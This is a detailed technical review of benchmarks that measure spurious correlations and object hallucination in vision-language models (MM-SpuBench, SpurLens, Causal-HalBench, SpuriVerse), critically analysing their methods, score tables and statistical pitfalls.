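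The larger open models scored much higher. LLaVA-v1.6, with a 34-billion-parameter language model, reached 74.71%, and InternVL, with a 20-billion-parameter one, reached 77.00%, close to GPT-4o's 77.97%. Ye and colleagues conclude that size and a better connection between vision and language make models more resistant to spurious bias.

The three LLaVA-v1.6 models all start from the same CLIP encoder that was used to select the images, so every question concerns a picture that this encoder misclassified. Accuracy nevertheless rose from 32.59% to 50.12% to 74.71% as the language model grew. The largest model could evidently recover the right answer from the encoder's vectors in most cases, at least when it had only four options. This does not fit well with the conclusion that a skewed encoder largely determines the behaviour of the whole model. The larger language models may have relied less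 on spurious cues, or they may simply have been better at understanding questions and eliminating options.

Part of the difference in results between the proprietary and open models may come from the prompt. Ye and colleagues asked the proprietary models for a choice and a one-sentence explanation, but asked the open models only for a choice, because the smaller ones could not explain their answers reliably.

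### A hint about the type of cue

Ye and colleagues also gave the proprietary models a second prompt that named the type of spurious correlation in the image and told the model to think step by step. They call this condition "chain-of-thought", but it also includes a hint that would not be available in ordinary use. Someone who asks what is on the bathroom floor, for example, doesn't know in advance that the background may mislead the model.

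| Model | Ordinary prompt | With hint and reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.06 | 47.93 | −10.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.06 | 54.76 | +2.70 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.82 | 72.08 | −2.74 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.18 | 81.68 | +4.50 |
| GPT-4V | 80.90 | 83.22 | +2.32 |
| GPT-4o | 77.97 | 77.05 | −0.92 |

Ye and colleagues see the gains of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus as a sign that strong reasoning and information about the cue can reduce the bias. GPT-4o did slightly worse, which does not fit this explanation.

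The two largest changes also seem to rest on incomplete sets of answers. Claude 3 Opus's orientation score in the second condition, 79.66%, doesn't match any number of correct answers out of 70, the full set of orientation questions, but it does match 47 out of 59. Gemini's orientation score fits a total of at most 52 questions. The same check on the 53 lighting questions gives 50 answers for Opus and 48 for Gemini. Perhaps the two models gave no usable answer to the remaining questions and the calculation left those questions out, although the paper defines accuracy over all questions.

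Missing answers don't explain all of Gemini's drop. It got 32 lighting questions right with the ordinary prompt and 23 with the hint, so its score with the hint would still be lower if all five missing answers had been correct. The other four models have complete or nearly complete sets of answers, and their scores changed by at most 2.7 points in either direction. The experiment provides little evidence that naming the type of cue helps much, and no evidence that it helps every model.

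Gemini's result raises the possibility that the hint can mislead. If a model processes the word "background" before it looks for the boot, it may focus more on the bathroom. To test this, researchers would need to separate the effects of the two changes, for example by prompting the model to reason without giving it the hint.

### How much of the error comes from the cue?

MM-SpuBench contains no matched question in which the cue is absent. If a model mistakes the boot for a waste bin, nobody knows whether it would have recognised the same boot in a hallway. Accuracy alone cannot settle this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model recognises the object in a share r of the questions, follows the cue to a wrong option in a share s, and guesses among the four options in the rest. Its expected accuracy is

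r + (1 − r − s) / 4

LLaVA-v1.6-13B's score of 50.12% does not show how much it relies on cues. A model would score 50% if it recognised half of the objects and followed the cue for the rest, but also if it recognised a third of the objects, never followed a cue and guessed the rest.

Counting how often a model chooses each wrong option would help separate guessing from reliance on a cue, because guesses should spread evenly over the three wrong options, while a model relying on a cue should favour one of them. Testing the model on a matched image without the cue, as in the hydrant comparison, would be even better.

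The choice of images makes the missing comparison more important. ObjectNet's photographers deliberately placed objects in unusual positions and rooms, and selecting images that CLIP got wrong then removed the easy cases. Sketches and blurred photographs are difficult for reasons mostly unrelated to any particular cue. Even a model that had learned no spurious correlations would probably score low on such a collection. As with CounterAnimal, the selection also favours models whose weaknesses differ from CLIP's.

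A similar concern applies to GPT-4V, which wrote the questions and then scored highest with the ordinary prompt. It had the true label when writing the questions but not when answering them, so it could not simply repeat its own answers. Still, it would tend to write descriptions that match its own reading of the image. If it mistook a bath mat for a towel while writing a question, it would probably do so again while answering, whereas another model might not recognize anything in the image as a towel. Human filtering should have caught the worst cases.

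The size of this advantage is unknown, but it was probably modest. GPT-4V led GPT-4o by 2.9 points and Claude 3 Opus by 3.7, and it still got about a fifth of its own questions wrong. A simple check would be to have Claude or Gemini write questions for the same images and see whether the ranking changes.

The 2024 experiments also didn't test the models without the images. The correct option has to match a real object, while GPT-4V made up the other three, and a careful reader can sometimes spot the difference from the wording alone. A model that did this would gain accuracy without recognizing core attributes. So although a low score might overstate a model's reliance on cues, a high score might also overstate its robustness.

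### The revised version and newer models

The revised paper appeared at KDD 2026, a data mining conference. It presents the benchmark as images paired with classes and annotated with core and spurious attributes, and adds a measure called the Conditional Generation Likelihood Advantage. As its name indicates, this measure is based on how likely a model is to generate a given text, whereas accuracy depends only on which option the model picks.

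Likelihoods can show differences between models that accuracy does not. If one model gives "boot" a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, both choose the right option, but the first is much closer to a mistake. A matched image is still needed, because a blurred picture can lower the probability of the right answer as easily as a misleading bathroom background can. Likelihoods also require access to a model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. With both measures, Ye and colleagues again found that models rely on spurious correlations, and they describe this reliance as hard to mitigate on their benchmark.

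*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports more success with mitigation and gives scores for two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Its method, PURGE, further trains a model on two groups of photographs. In the most successful variant, one group shows an object without its usual surroundings, and the other shows the surroundings without the object. The training preserves the answer "yes" for the first group and makes it less likely for the second. Each group has about 8,000 examples, and the vision encoder stays unchanged.

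| Model | MM-SpuBench accuracy before | After training the language model | After also training the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 59.7 | 64.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1 | 64.3 | – |

Qwen3.5-9B has no separate connector to train in this set-up, hence the empty cell.

The starting scores warrant caution. Ye and colleagues measured 32.59% for LLaVA-v1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 27 points below the figure here. The two groups may have used different versions, since LLaVA-v1.6 comes with more than one language model of that size. Differences in the prompt, or in how the researchers extracted the model's answer, could also produce a gap like this. Either way, the 2024 and 2026 scores don't belong in a single ranking. Oddly, Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, scored almost 14 points below the older Qwen3-VL-8B.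 All three models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the most capable current systems.

The scores after training are also inconsistent. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy after PURGE is 71.9% in the main results but 78.3% in a separate question-by-question analysis of the same 2,400 questions. In that analysis, the training corrected 464 answers and made 18 correct answers wrong. PURGE clearly improves the model's accuracy, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

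More practice at questions about objects may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because the choice of training examples also mattered. The researchers tested three ways of choosing them, with the same training budget for each, and Qwen3-VL-8B's final accuracy ranged from 78.3% to 88.7%. The weakest variant used images with the object or the background masked out, and the strongest used intact photographs sorted by object and cue. However, masked images are also less natural and may be less useful for training in general. Training a model on the same intact photographs without the sorting would show how much of the gain comes from separating objects from their surroundings.

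Training left the encoder unchanged, yet Qwen3-VL-8B answered about 15% more of the questions correctly afterwards. Whatever the cause of the improvement, the encoder had already passed on enough information to identify the object in those questions, and the later parts of the model had failed to use it.

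## SpurLens: measuring the effect of one cue at a time

SpurLens compares images with a cue to images without it, which MM-SpuBench does not do. Hosseini and colleagues rank real photographs by how clearly one cue appears in them, ask a model whether a certain object is present, and compare its answers for photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking.

### Four groups of photographs

An object and a cue divide photographs into four groups. For fire hydrants and streets, they are:

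| | Street | No street |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | A hydrant at the kerb | A hydrant in a warehouse |
| No hydrant | An ordinary street | A living room |

The question is always whether the image contains a fire hydrant. Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers in the top row, where "yes" is correct. Hallucination rate (HR) is the share of "yes" answers in the bottom row, where it is wrong. The spurious gap is the difference between the two columns:

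PA gap = p(yes | object, cue) − p(yes | object, no cue)

HR gap = p(yes | no object, cue) − p(yes | no object, no cue)

A model that says "yes" whenever it sees a street would have a large gap in both rows.

Hosseini and colleagues also relate the gap to the definition of bias in MM-SpuBench. If α is the share of the object's photographs that lack the cue, then

PA(with cue) − PA(overall) = α × PA gap

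Suppose a model recognises 96% of hydrants in streets and 83% elsewhere, a gap of 13 points, and that one hydrant photograph in ten has no street. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, only 1.3 points below its accuracy in streets. A strong correlation makes α small, so a large gap can have little effect on average accuracy.

### How the pipeline finds a cue

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects and background elements that commonly appear with the target object.
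2. Further GPT-4 prompts filter the list. A cue has to be able to exist without the object and must not be part of it. It also fails if nearly all its instances come with the object, or if nearly all instances of the object come with it. Other prompts remove things that a detector cannot outline, such as sunlight, as well as synonyms, obscure words and lookalikes.
3. OWLv2, a detector that can search for anything one names, scores every photograph for each remaining cue. The score is its highest confidence that some region shows the cue.
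4. The model under test sees the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. It answers "yes" or "no" to three wordings of the same question.
5. The cue with the largest gap becomes the SpurLens cue for that object and that model. The published figures average these gaps over all object classes.

The photographs come from three sets. The first is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 types of object. Hosseini and colleagues used every type except "person", with K = 100. The second, HardImageNet, has 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. The third has 100 ImageNet classes, some of which, such as the howler monkey, are also in HardImageNet. K is 50 for both ImageNet sets.

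Measuring hallucination requires photographs without the object. For COCO, these showed other things from the object's broad category, so a test for forks would use pictures of other kitchen items. For ImageNet, they were 5,000 random photographs from other classes.

The detector seems reliable enough for this purpose. Human annotators agreed with it on about 92% of the top and bottom ten COCO photographs and 89% of the ImageNet ones. For 20 pairs of object and cue, gaps based on human labels correlated almost perfectly with the automatic ones (r = 0.988).

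The filters are less convincing, because the final cues include a turbine for aeroplanes and a hitch for trucks, which are arguably parts of the object. A photograph with a visible hitch probably also shows the truck up close, which would make the truck easier to recognise.

### Recognising objects without the cue

All five models recognised fewer objects when the cue was missing. Accuracy is in percent, with the cue first and without it second.

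| Model | HardImageNet | ImageNet subset | COCO | COCO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 / 88.2 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 20.4 |

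Qwen3.5-9B, the only 2026 model in the table, has the smallest gap on COCO. But its gaps on the two ImageNet sets are larger than those of Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, so these results don't show steady progress. Hosseini and colleagues also report results by class on HardImageNet for a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. That model's gap was 2.0 points for seat belts, with headrests as the cue, and 22.7 points for gymnastic horizontal bars, with foam pits as the cue.

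The effect depends heavily on the object. On COCO, no model had a gap above 3 points for zebras or giraffes, which look distinctive. For computer keyboards, with a wrist rest as the cue, the gap ranged from 19.1 points for Llama-3.2 to 67.2 for GPT-4o-mini. For all five models, the strongest cue for fire hydrants was a storm drain, with gaps between 11.3 and 21.3 points.

When shown ties without a suit, GPT-4o contradicted itself by answering that the image "features a collection of ties" but that "no actual tie is present". Other failures are less clear. When the usual motorcycling gloves were missing, GPT-4o said that a person was riding a scooter, not a motorcycle, which might have been true.

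COCO's labels do contain errors of this kind. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the labels for 500 COCO images used in POPE, an older benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were labelled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included scooters labelled as motorcycles and parsley labelled as broccoli. If such mistakes are more common where the usual surroundings are missing, SpurLens counts some correct "no" answers as failures.

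Real photographs also differ in more than the cue. A vase without flowers may be a small item at the back of a room, and a bus without a kerb may be far away in traffic. SpurLens doesn't hold size, distance or occlusion constant, so these may account for part of the recognition gap between photographs with and without the cue.

### Reporting objects that are not there

Hallucination rates rose sharply when the cue was present. The table gives the rates in percent, first with the cue and then without it, and the ratio between them.

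| Model | ImageNet subset | Ratio | COCO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 / 0.5 | 24 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8 / 1.9 | 10 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 23 |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 18 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 / 0.2 | 26 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 8.0 |

Hosseini and colleagues write that the rate was at least 18 times higher with the cue on ImageNet and at least 5 times higher on COCO. But Qwen3.5-9B's ratio on ImageNet is only about 10, and Llama-3.2's ratio on COCO is just under 5. The ratios are also sensitive to small errors because the rates without the cue are so low. For example, GPT-4o-mini's rate without the cue is rounded to 0.2%, so its ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 35. The difference in percentage points is a more stable measure.

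The effect also appears when the prompt doesn't ask about the object. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to describe COCO images in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it, a difference that a tendency to agree with the question cannot explain.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem here, because a cue often indicates that the object really is present. Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE questions about objects that COCO lists as absent. Among objects chosen at random, 0.3% were present and 1.3% were ambiguous. Among objects chosen because they often appear with those in the image, 2.2% were present and 7.3% were ambiguous. If a model answered "yes" in all these cases, they alone would make its rate of "yes" answers about 8 points higher for the second group.

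That figure is an upper limit for POPE, and SpurLens uses different images, but it is still large compared with the COCO gaps, which range from 6.5 to 19.2 points. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this test because COCO's annotators had often failed to mark them, but similar problems probably remain. For four of the five models, the strongest cue for a hallucinated cup was tea, which is usually in some kind of cup. Mustard raised Llama-3.2's hallucination rate for "sandwich" by 67.7 points, but COCO has a separate label for hot dogs, which many people would also call sandwiches.

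ImageNet has a related weakness. Each photograph has only one label, so a picture from another class can contain the target object unrecorded. The model is certainly plainly wrong in some cases, but relabelling the photographs that produce the largest gaps would show how common these cases are.

### The cost of choosing the largest gap

SpurLens reports the strongest of up to 32 cues for each object, so its averages overstate the effect of a typical cue. Even if no cue had any effect, some rankings would by chance put more of the difficult photographs at the bottom, and the largest gap would still be well above zero.

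Hosseini and colleagues measured this with a random baseline. For each object, they ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, then repeated the procedure 16 times and averaged the results. They did so for the four older models:

| Model | HardImageNet: SpurLens | HardImageNet: random | COCO: SpurLens | COCO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
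| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

On COCO, random rankings produced a gap more than half as large as the SpurLens gap for every model. On HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap was barely larger than its baseline.

The baseline is about as large as expected from chance. With two groups of 100 photographs and an accuracy of 88%, the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The largest of 16 independent differences is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, or about 8 points.

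However, subtracting the whole baseline would overcorrect. If one cue has a much stronger effect than the others, it will usually have the largest gap even without chance. Chance can add no more to that gap than the largest chance difference among all the cues. The true average gap for the chosen cues on COCO should therefore be roughly between 6.5 and 15.2 points for Qwen2-VL, and between 9.8 and 20.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The lower bounds may be slightly too high, since more than 16 cues can pass the filters.

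The human checks confirm that the detector finds storm drains, but even correctly detected storm drains can have the largest gap by chance. A simple remedy would be to choose the cue using half of the photographs and measure its gap on the other half.

Hosseini and colleagues do not use the gaps to rank models, which is sensible because each model has its own set of chosen cues and chance inflates the gap more for less accurate models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, has both the lowest accuracy on COCO and the highest random baseline.

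Another hallucination test, with no chosen cue, compared 500 photographs from each COCO object's broad category with 500 from other categories, or 100 of each for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2-VL reported the absent object in 3.1% of the related photographs and 1.0% of the unrelated ones. The rates were 9.6% and 3.1% for Llama-3.2, 5.5% and 1.2% for LLaVA-v1.6, and 2.6% and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These differences of 2 to 6.5 points are much smaller than the SpurLens gaps and better reflect the general effect of related surroundings. But photographs from the same category also contain more lookalikes, such as vans in a test for trucks.

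SpurLens may also miss some cues, since it can only test those that GPT-4 suggests. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for groups of similar pictures in which a model reports an absent object. One version of the search started from a language model's suggestions. The other first adjusted generated images until the model under test reported the object but a detector did not, and then looked for real photographs like them. For PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, the first version found 1,892 groups and the second found 3,895.

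The explanation was obvious for some groups, such as sheet music that led the model to report a cello, but not for others. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist, although the beads in the pictures had no leopard pattern. GPT-4 would probably not list beads as something that commonly appears with leopards.

### Removing the object from the photograph

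In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues took photographs that contained the object and removed it from the model's input. Before the vision encoder processed each picture, they dropped every image patch that the object touched, because blacking out the object would leave a recognisable silhouette. For Qwen2-VL, these patches were blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. When they asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with a picture of a blacked-out monkey, it described an animal's silhouette floating in the air. With the patches dropped, it reported nothing unusual.

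The models still reported the missing object very often (in percent):

| Model | HardImageNet, with cue | HardImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 34.8 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 16.4 |

These rates are far higher than those for photographs that never contained the object. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models handle such incomplete images badly because the images are unlike the training data. Another likely reason is that the rest of the picture still contains evidence of the object. A person in a skier's crouch on a slope almost certainly has skis, and a human viewer with part of the picture missing might also say so. A model that infers this is relying on context, but the inference would have been correct for the original photograph.

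But some hallucinations occur without any visual context. In the test with completely black images, Qwen2-VL hallucinated COCO objects 5.5% of the time, and Llama-3.2 did so 4.0% of the time.

### Five prompts, and a trade-off

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps through prompting. They tested five strategies on Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-v1.6:

- taking a majority vote over three wordings of the question
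- asking for a general description of the image first
- telling the model to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds
- adding a list of possible cues to that warning
- naming the strongest cue that SpurLens had found.

The last strategy gives the model information from the test itself, but it didn't remove the gaps either. The table shows the spurious gap in points for three of the five strategies. The recognition tests use HardImageNet, and the hallucination tests use Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs contain the cues for 100 classes but not the objects themselves.

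| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Majority vote | Description first | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, recognition | 6.2 | 6.1 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, hallucination | 8.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.2, recognition | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2, hallucination | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, recognition | 6.2 | 6.0 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, hallucination | 10.4 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

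Asking the model to describe the image first roughly halved the hallucination gap for all three models, so Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that no strategy made the gap substantially smaller is too strong for hallucination. But the same prompt doubled Qwen2-VL's recognition gap and nearly tripled LLaVA's. A model that has just described a scene without mentioning the object is more likely to answer "no", which is correct if the object is absent but wrong if it is present and the model missed it because it was small or out of place.

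The warning about misleading backgrounds made hallucination worse. With the cue present, LLaVA-v1.6 reported absent objects in 24.6% of images, up from 12.5% with the ordinary prompt. The warning also told models not to "ignore real objects", which may have encouraged them to answer "yes". Most of these changes look like shifts in how readily a model answers "yes". Only the majority vote improved results on both tests for all three models, and the gains were small. Yang and colleagues tried similar prompts on SpuriVerse's multiple-choice questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning or warning about spurious features.

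### How much comes from the vision encoder?

Hosseini and colleagues trained classifiers on Qwen2-VL's encoder, and these had about the same average gap on HardImageNet as the full model, roughly 6 points. They averaged the vectors of all patches in an image into a single vector and trained a simple yes/no classifier for each class. They tested the classifiers on the 100 photographs with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest, which they had kept out of the training data.

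The similar averages suggest a common source, but the class-by-class results are less clear. In a separate comparison with larger training sets, the classifiers' gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 with the full model's, or 0.48 by rank. With 15 classes, neither correlation is strong evidence of a link. Hosseini and colleagues call the encoder "largely responsible" in one place and "partially responsible" in another, and the second description fits the data better.

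Averaging the patches is also a problem because it can hide small objects. When a hockey puck covers one patch out of hundreds, the average vector mostly represents the ice. The classifier would then depend on the surroundings even if the encoder had represented the puck perfectly in its own patch. The full model receives the patches separately, so it could in principle still find the puck.

### Causal-HalBench: replacing the accompanying object

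SpurLens compares different photographs, so it does not separate the effect of a cue from the effects of other differences between them. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) instead edits the photograph to test how models react when an object that usually accompanies another one disappears.

Xu and colleagues began with COCO photographs and picked one object to replace and an accompanying object to keep. They then used Gemini to choose a replacement from the objects that least often appear with the kept one, and FLUX, an image generator, to paint it into the photograph. In their illustration, a bear replaces a skier and has the skis under its paw. After manual filtering, the benchmark had 757 original images, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 yes/no questions.

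The questions ask about three kinds of object:

- The kept object, such as the skis, is in both versions. The loss of accuracy after the edit measures how much the model relied on the skier to recognise them.
- An absent object that often appears with the replaced one, perhaps a backpack, is in neither version. The gain in accuracy after the edit measures how much the skier encouraged the model to report it.
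- The inserted object, such as the bear, is only in the edited version. Xu and colleagues call the share of "no" answers a hallucination rate, but it is a rate of missed objects.

The table gives the results in percent or percentage points. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy on the kept objects in the edited images.

| Model | Loss on kept objects | Gain on absent objects | Inserted objects missed | Kept objects missed |
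|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 | 13.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 26.2 |

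The losses on kept objects are consistent but small, and the editing could have caused some of them. Xu and colleagues extended the repainted area beyond the outline of the replaced object, so the generator may have damaged parts of a neighbouring one. They acknowledge this risk. They also used CLIP to confirm that the repainted area resembled the new object more than the old one, but they did not check the neighbouring objects. Replacing a skier with another skier would show how much the repainting itself lowers accuracy.

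The gains on absent objects come closer to measuring hallucination from a cue. They are substantial for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 and at most 2.8 points for the other seven models. Label errors mostly cancel out, because the question is the same before and after the edit. They would not cancel out if, for example, a skier wore a backpack that COCO's annotators had missed. The edit would remove the backpack too, and the model would be right to change its answer from "yes" to "no".

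The missed insertions are hard to interpret as evidence of spurious correlations. Seven of the nine models missed the out-of-place objects less often than the kept ones in the same edited images. The inserted objects may be larger or more central, which would hide some effect of the odd setting, but the raw rate does not isolate that effect. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite this rate when they suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more susceptible than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" more often in general. It also missed 30% of the kept objects in the unedited photographs and correctly answered "no" for 97.6% of the absent ones.

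*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* adds results for two newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.5 points on the kept objects and gained 1.2 on the absent ones, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 5.1 and gained 1.7. Both models' results are within the range of the older models. After further training on photographs that contained either the object or the cue but not both, Qwen3.5-9B's loss fell to 3.2 points and its gain to 0.6.

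However, these starting scores may be unreliable. The same paper reports 67.2% accuracy for LLaVA-1.6-7B on the POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, whereas Neuhaus and Hein measured about 92% for three versions of that model (also called LLaVA-NeXT). If the paper's prompts or how it read the answers lowered the starting scores, some of the improvement may come from the models learning to answer in the expected form.

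## SpuriVerse: 124 spurious correlations found in a model's errors

SpuriVerse covers more varied questions than SpurLens and Causal-HalBench, which test only whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Its questions include what the weather is like and what a man is about to do. Yang and colleagues, who presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks and looked for errors that a cue could explain, rather than listing likely cues in advance.

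### From 55,911 questions to 124

The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks: SEEDBench, SEEDBench2, NaturalBench and A-OKVQA.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions in the four benchmarks | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| Synthetic images confirmed the effect of the cue | 124 |

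Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. GPT-4o might answer "rainy" when asked about the weather. The sunlight is the core attribute and the umbrella is the cue. GPT-4o then receives the picture again, with its own answer and the correct one, and names two attributes that may have misled it. The prompt states that the error "is most likely due to spurious correlation", which encourages GPT-4o to agree and makes human review more important. Two members of the team rejected almost nine in ten of the flagged questions and corrected the lists of attributes where necessary.

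Next, GPT-4o writes two short scene descriptions for which "sunny" is the right answer. One might show a woman crossing a sunlit square, and the other the same scene with an umbrella in her hand. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces ten pictures from each description. The team checked that the pictures matched the descriptions. This is important because image generators also learn to associate umbrellas with rain and might add dark clouds.

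Finally, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answer the question for all 20 pictures. The question stays in the benchmark if at least one model is at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the ten pictures without the umbrella than on the ten with it, a difference of at least three correct answers.

MM-SpuBench has no such step, so SpuriVerse has better evidence that its cues matter. But the pictures in the two groups were generated separately, so the woman's size or the brightness of the sky may also differ. The threshold is also low. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right in both groups would pass 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would pass 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Since 64% of the 194 candidates passed, chance cannot explain most of the selection, but some of the 124 correlations may have little effect.

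Each of the 124 questions comes with its original photograph and the ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 items. The pictures without the cue served only as a filter.

### The six categories

GPT-4.5 sorted the correlations into six categories, and the team checked its labels.

| Category | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Visual predominance | Overlooking someone who sits in the corner because another figure is jumping in the centre |
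| Object co-occurrence | Thinking that a person with ski poles is skiing when they are walking |
| Contextual cues | Thinking that a person is wet because they are near a lake |
| Physical properties | Taking a scarf for a stuffed toy because of its material |
| Visual resemblance | Taking a mannequin for a real person |
| Spatial relationships | Thinking that one person is kicking another because their legs are close together |

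Visual predominance accounts for 37.1% of the 124 correlations, and object co-occurrence, which would include the umbrella, accounts for 33.1%. Two (1.6%) are spatial, and the other three categories make up the remaining 28.2%.

The largest category fits the usual definition of a spurious correlation poorly. The model answers about the wrong person when a figure is jumping in the middle of the picture, but such a figure is not correlated with any particular answer in the training data. A mannequin has the same shape as a person, and shape is arguably a core attribute. SpuriVerse is therefore best understood as a collection of misleading pictures, many of which involve spurious correlations in the strict sense.

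### What the models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the synthetic pictures with the cue, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Original photographs | Synthetic, with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.00 | 41.60 | 77.87 |
| o4-mini | 33.87 | 50.45 | 83.69 |
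| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.06 | 44.97 | 80.74 |
| o3 | 31.94 | 50.34 | 85.05 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.45 | 36.74 | 79.35 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 29.68 | 28.61 | 71.32 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 28.71 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.06 | 35.92 | 71.50 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.10 | 43.32 | 78.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.65 | 41.21 | 76.69 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.32 | 29.89 | 73.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.32 | 35.27 | 81.89 |
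| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.77 | 40.19 | 78.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.87 | 23.95 | 75.58 |
| GPT-4o | 17.26 | 47.21 | 82.18 |
| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

Every model scored below random guessing on the original photographs. Random guessing scores more than 25% because some questions have fewer than four options. On the synthetic pictures, seven of the 15 models scored above random guessing, and o4-mini scored highest.

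In the paper's table, the model that reached 35.0% is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Yang and colleagues name Qwen-VL-Max in the introduction, and Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B in their discussion of the results. Those three names seem to be left over from the first version of the paper, where Qwen-VL-Max scored 37.1% and the other two scored 37.9%. The project page still gives 37.1% as the best score.

Some scores changed a lot between the two versions. LLaVA-v1.6 rose from 15.3% to 29.7% on the same 124 photographs, while Llama-3.2-11B fell from 37.9% to 25.3%. In the final version, Llama-3.2-11B also scored 35.5% in a separate experiment on prompts. With 124 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of about 8 points either way from sampling error alone. The ranking of most models on the original photographs therefore means little.

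No SpuriVerse scores for 2026 models appear to have been published. The newest models in the table date from 2025, so the benchmark cannot yet show whether current models are less easily misled.

### Why the scores fall below chance

Yang and colleagues chose the original photographs because GPT-4o had answered the questions about them wrongly. If GPT-4o always gave the same answer to the same question, it would score 0%, so its score of 17.26% mainly reflects how often its answer changes when it tries again. Choosing photographs this way doesn't lower the score expected from random guessing, so the comparison with chance makes the models look worse than they are.

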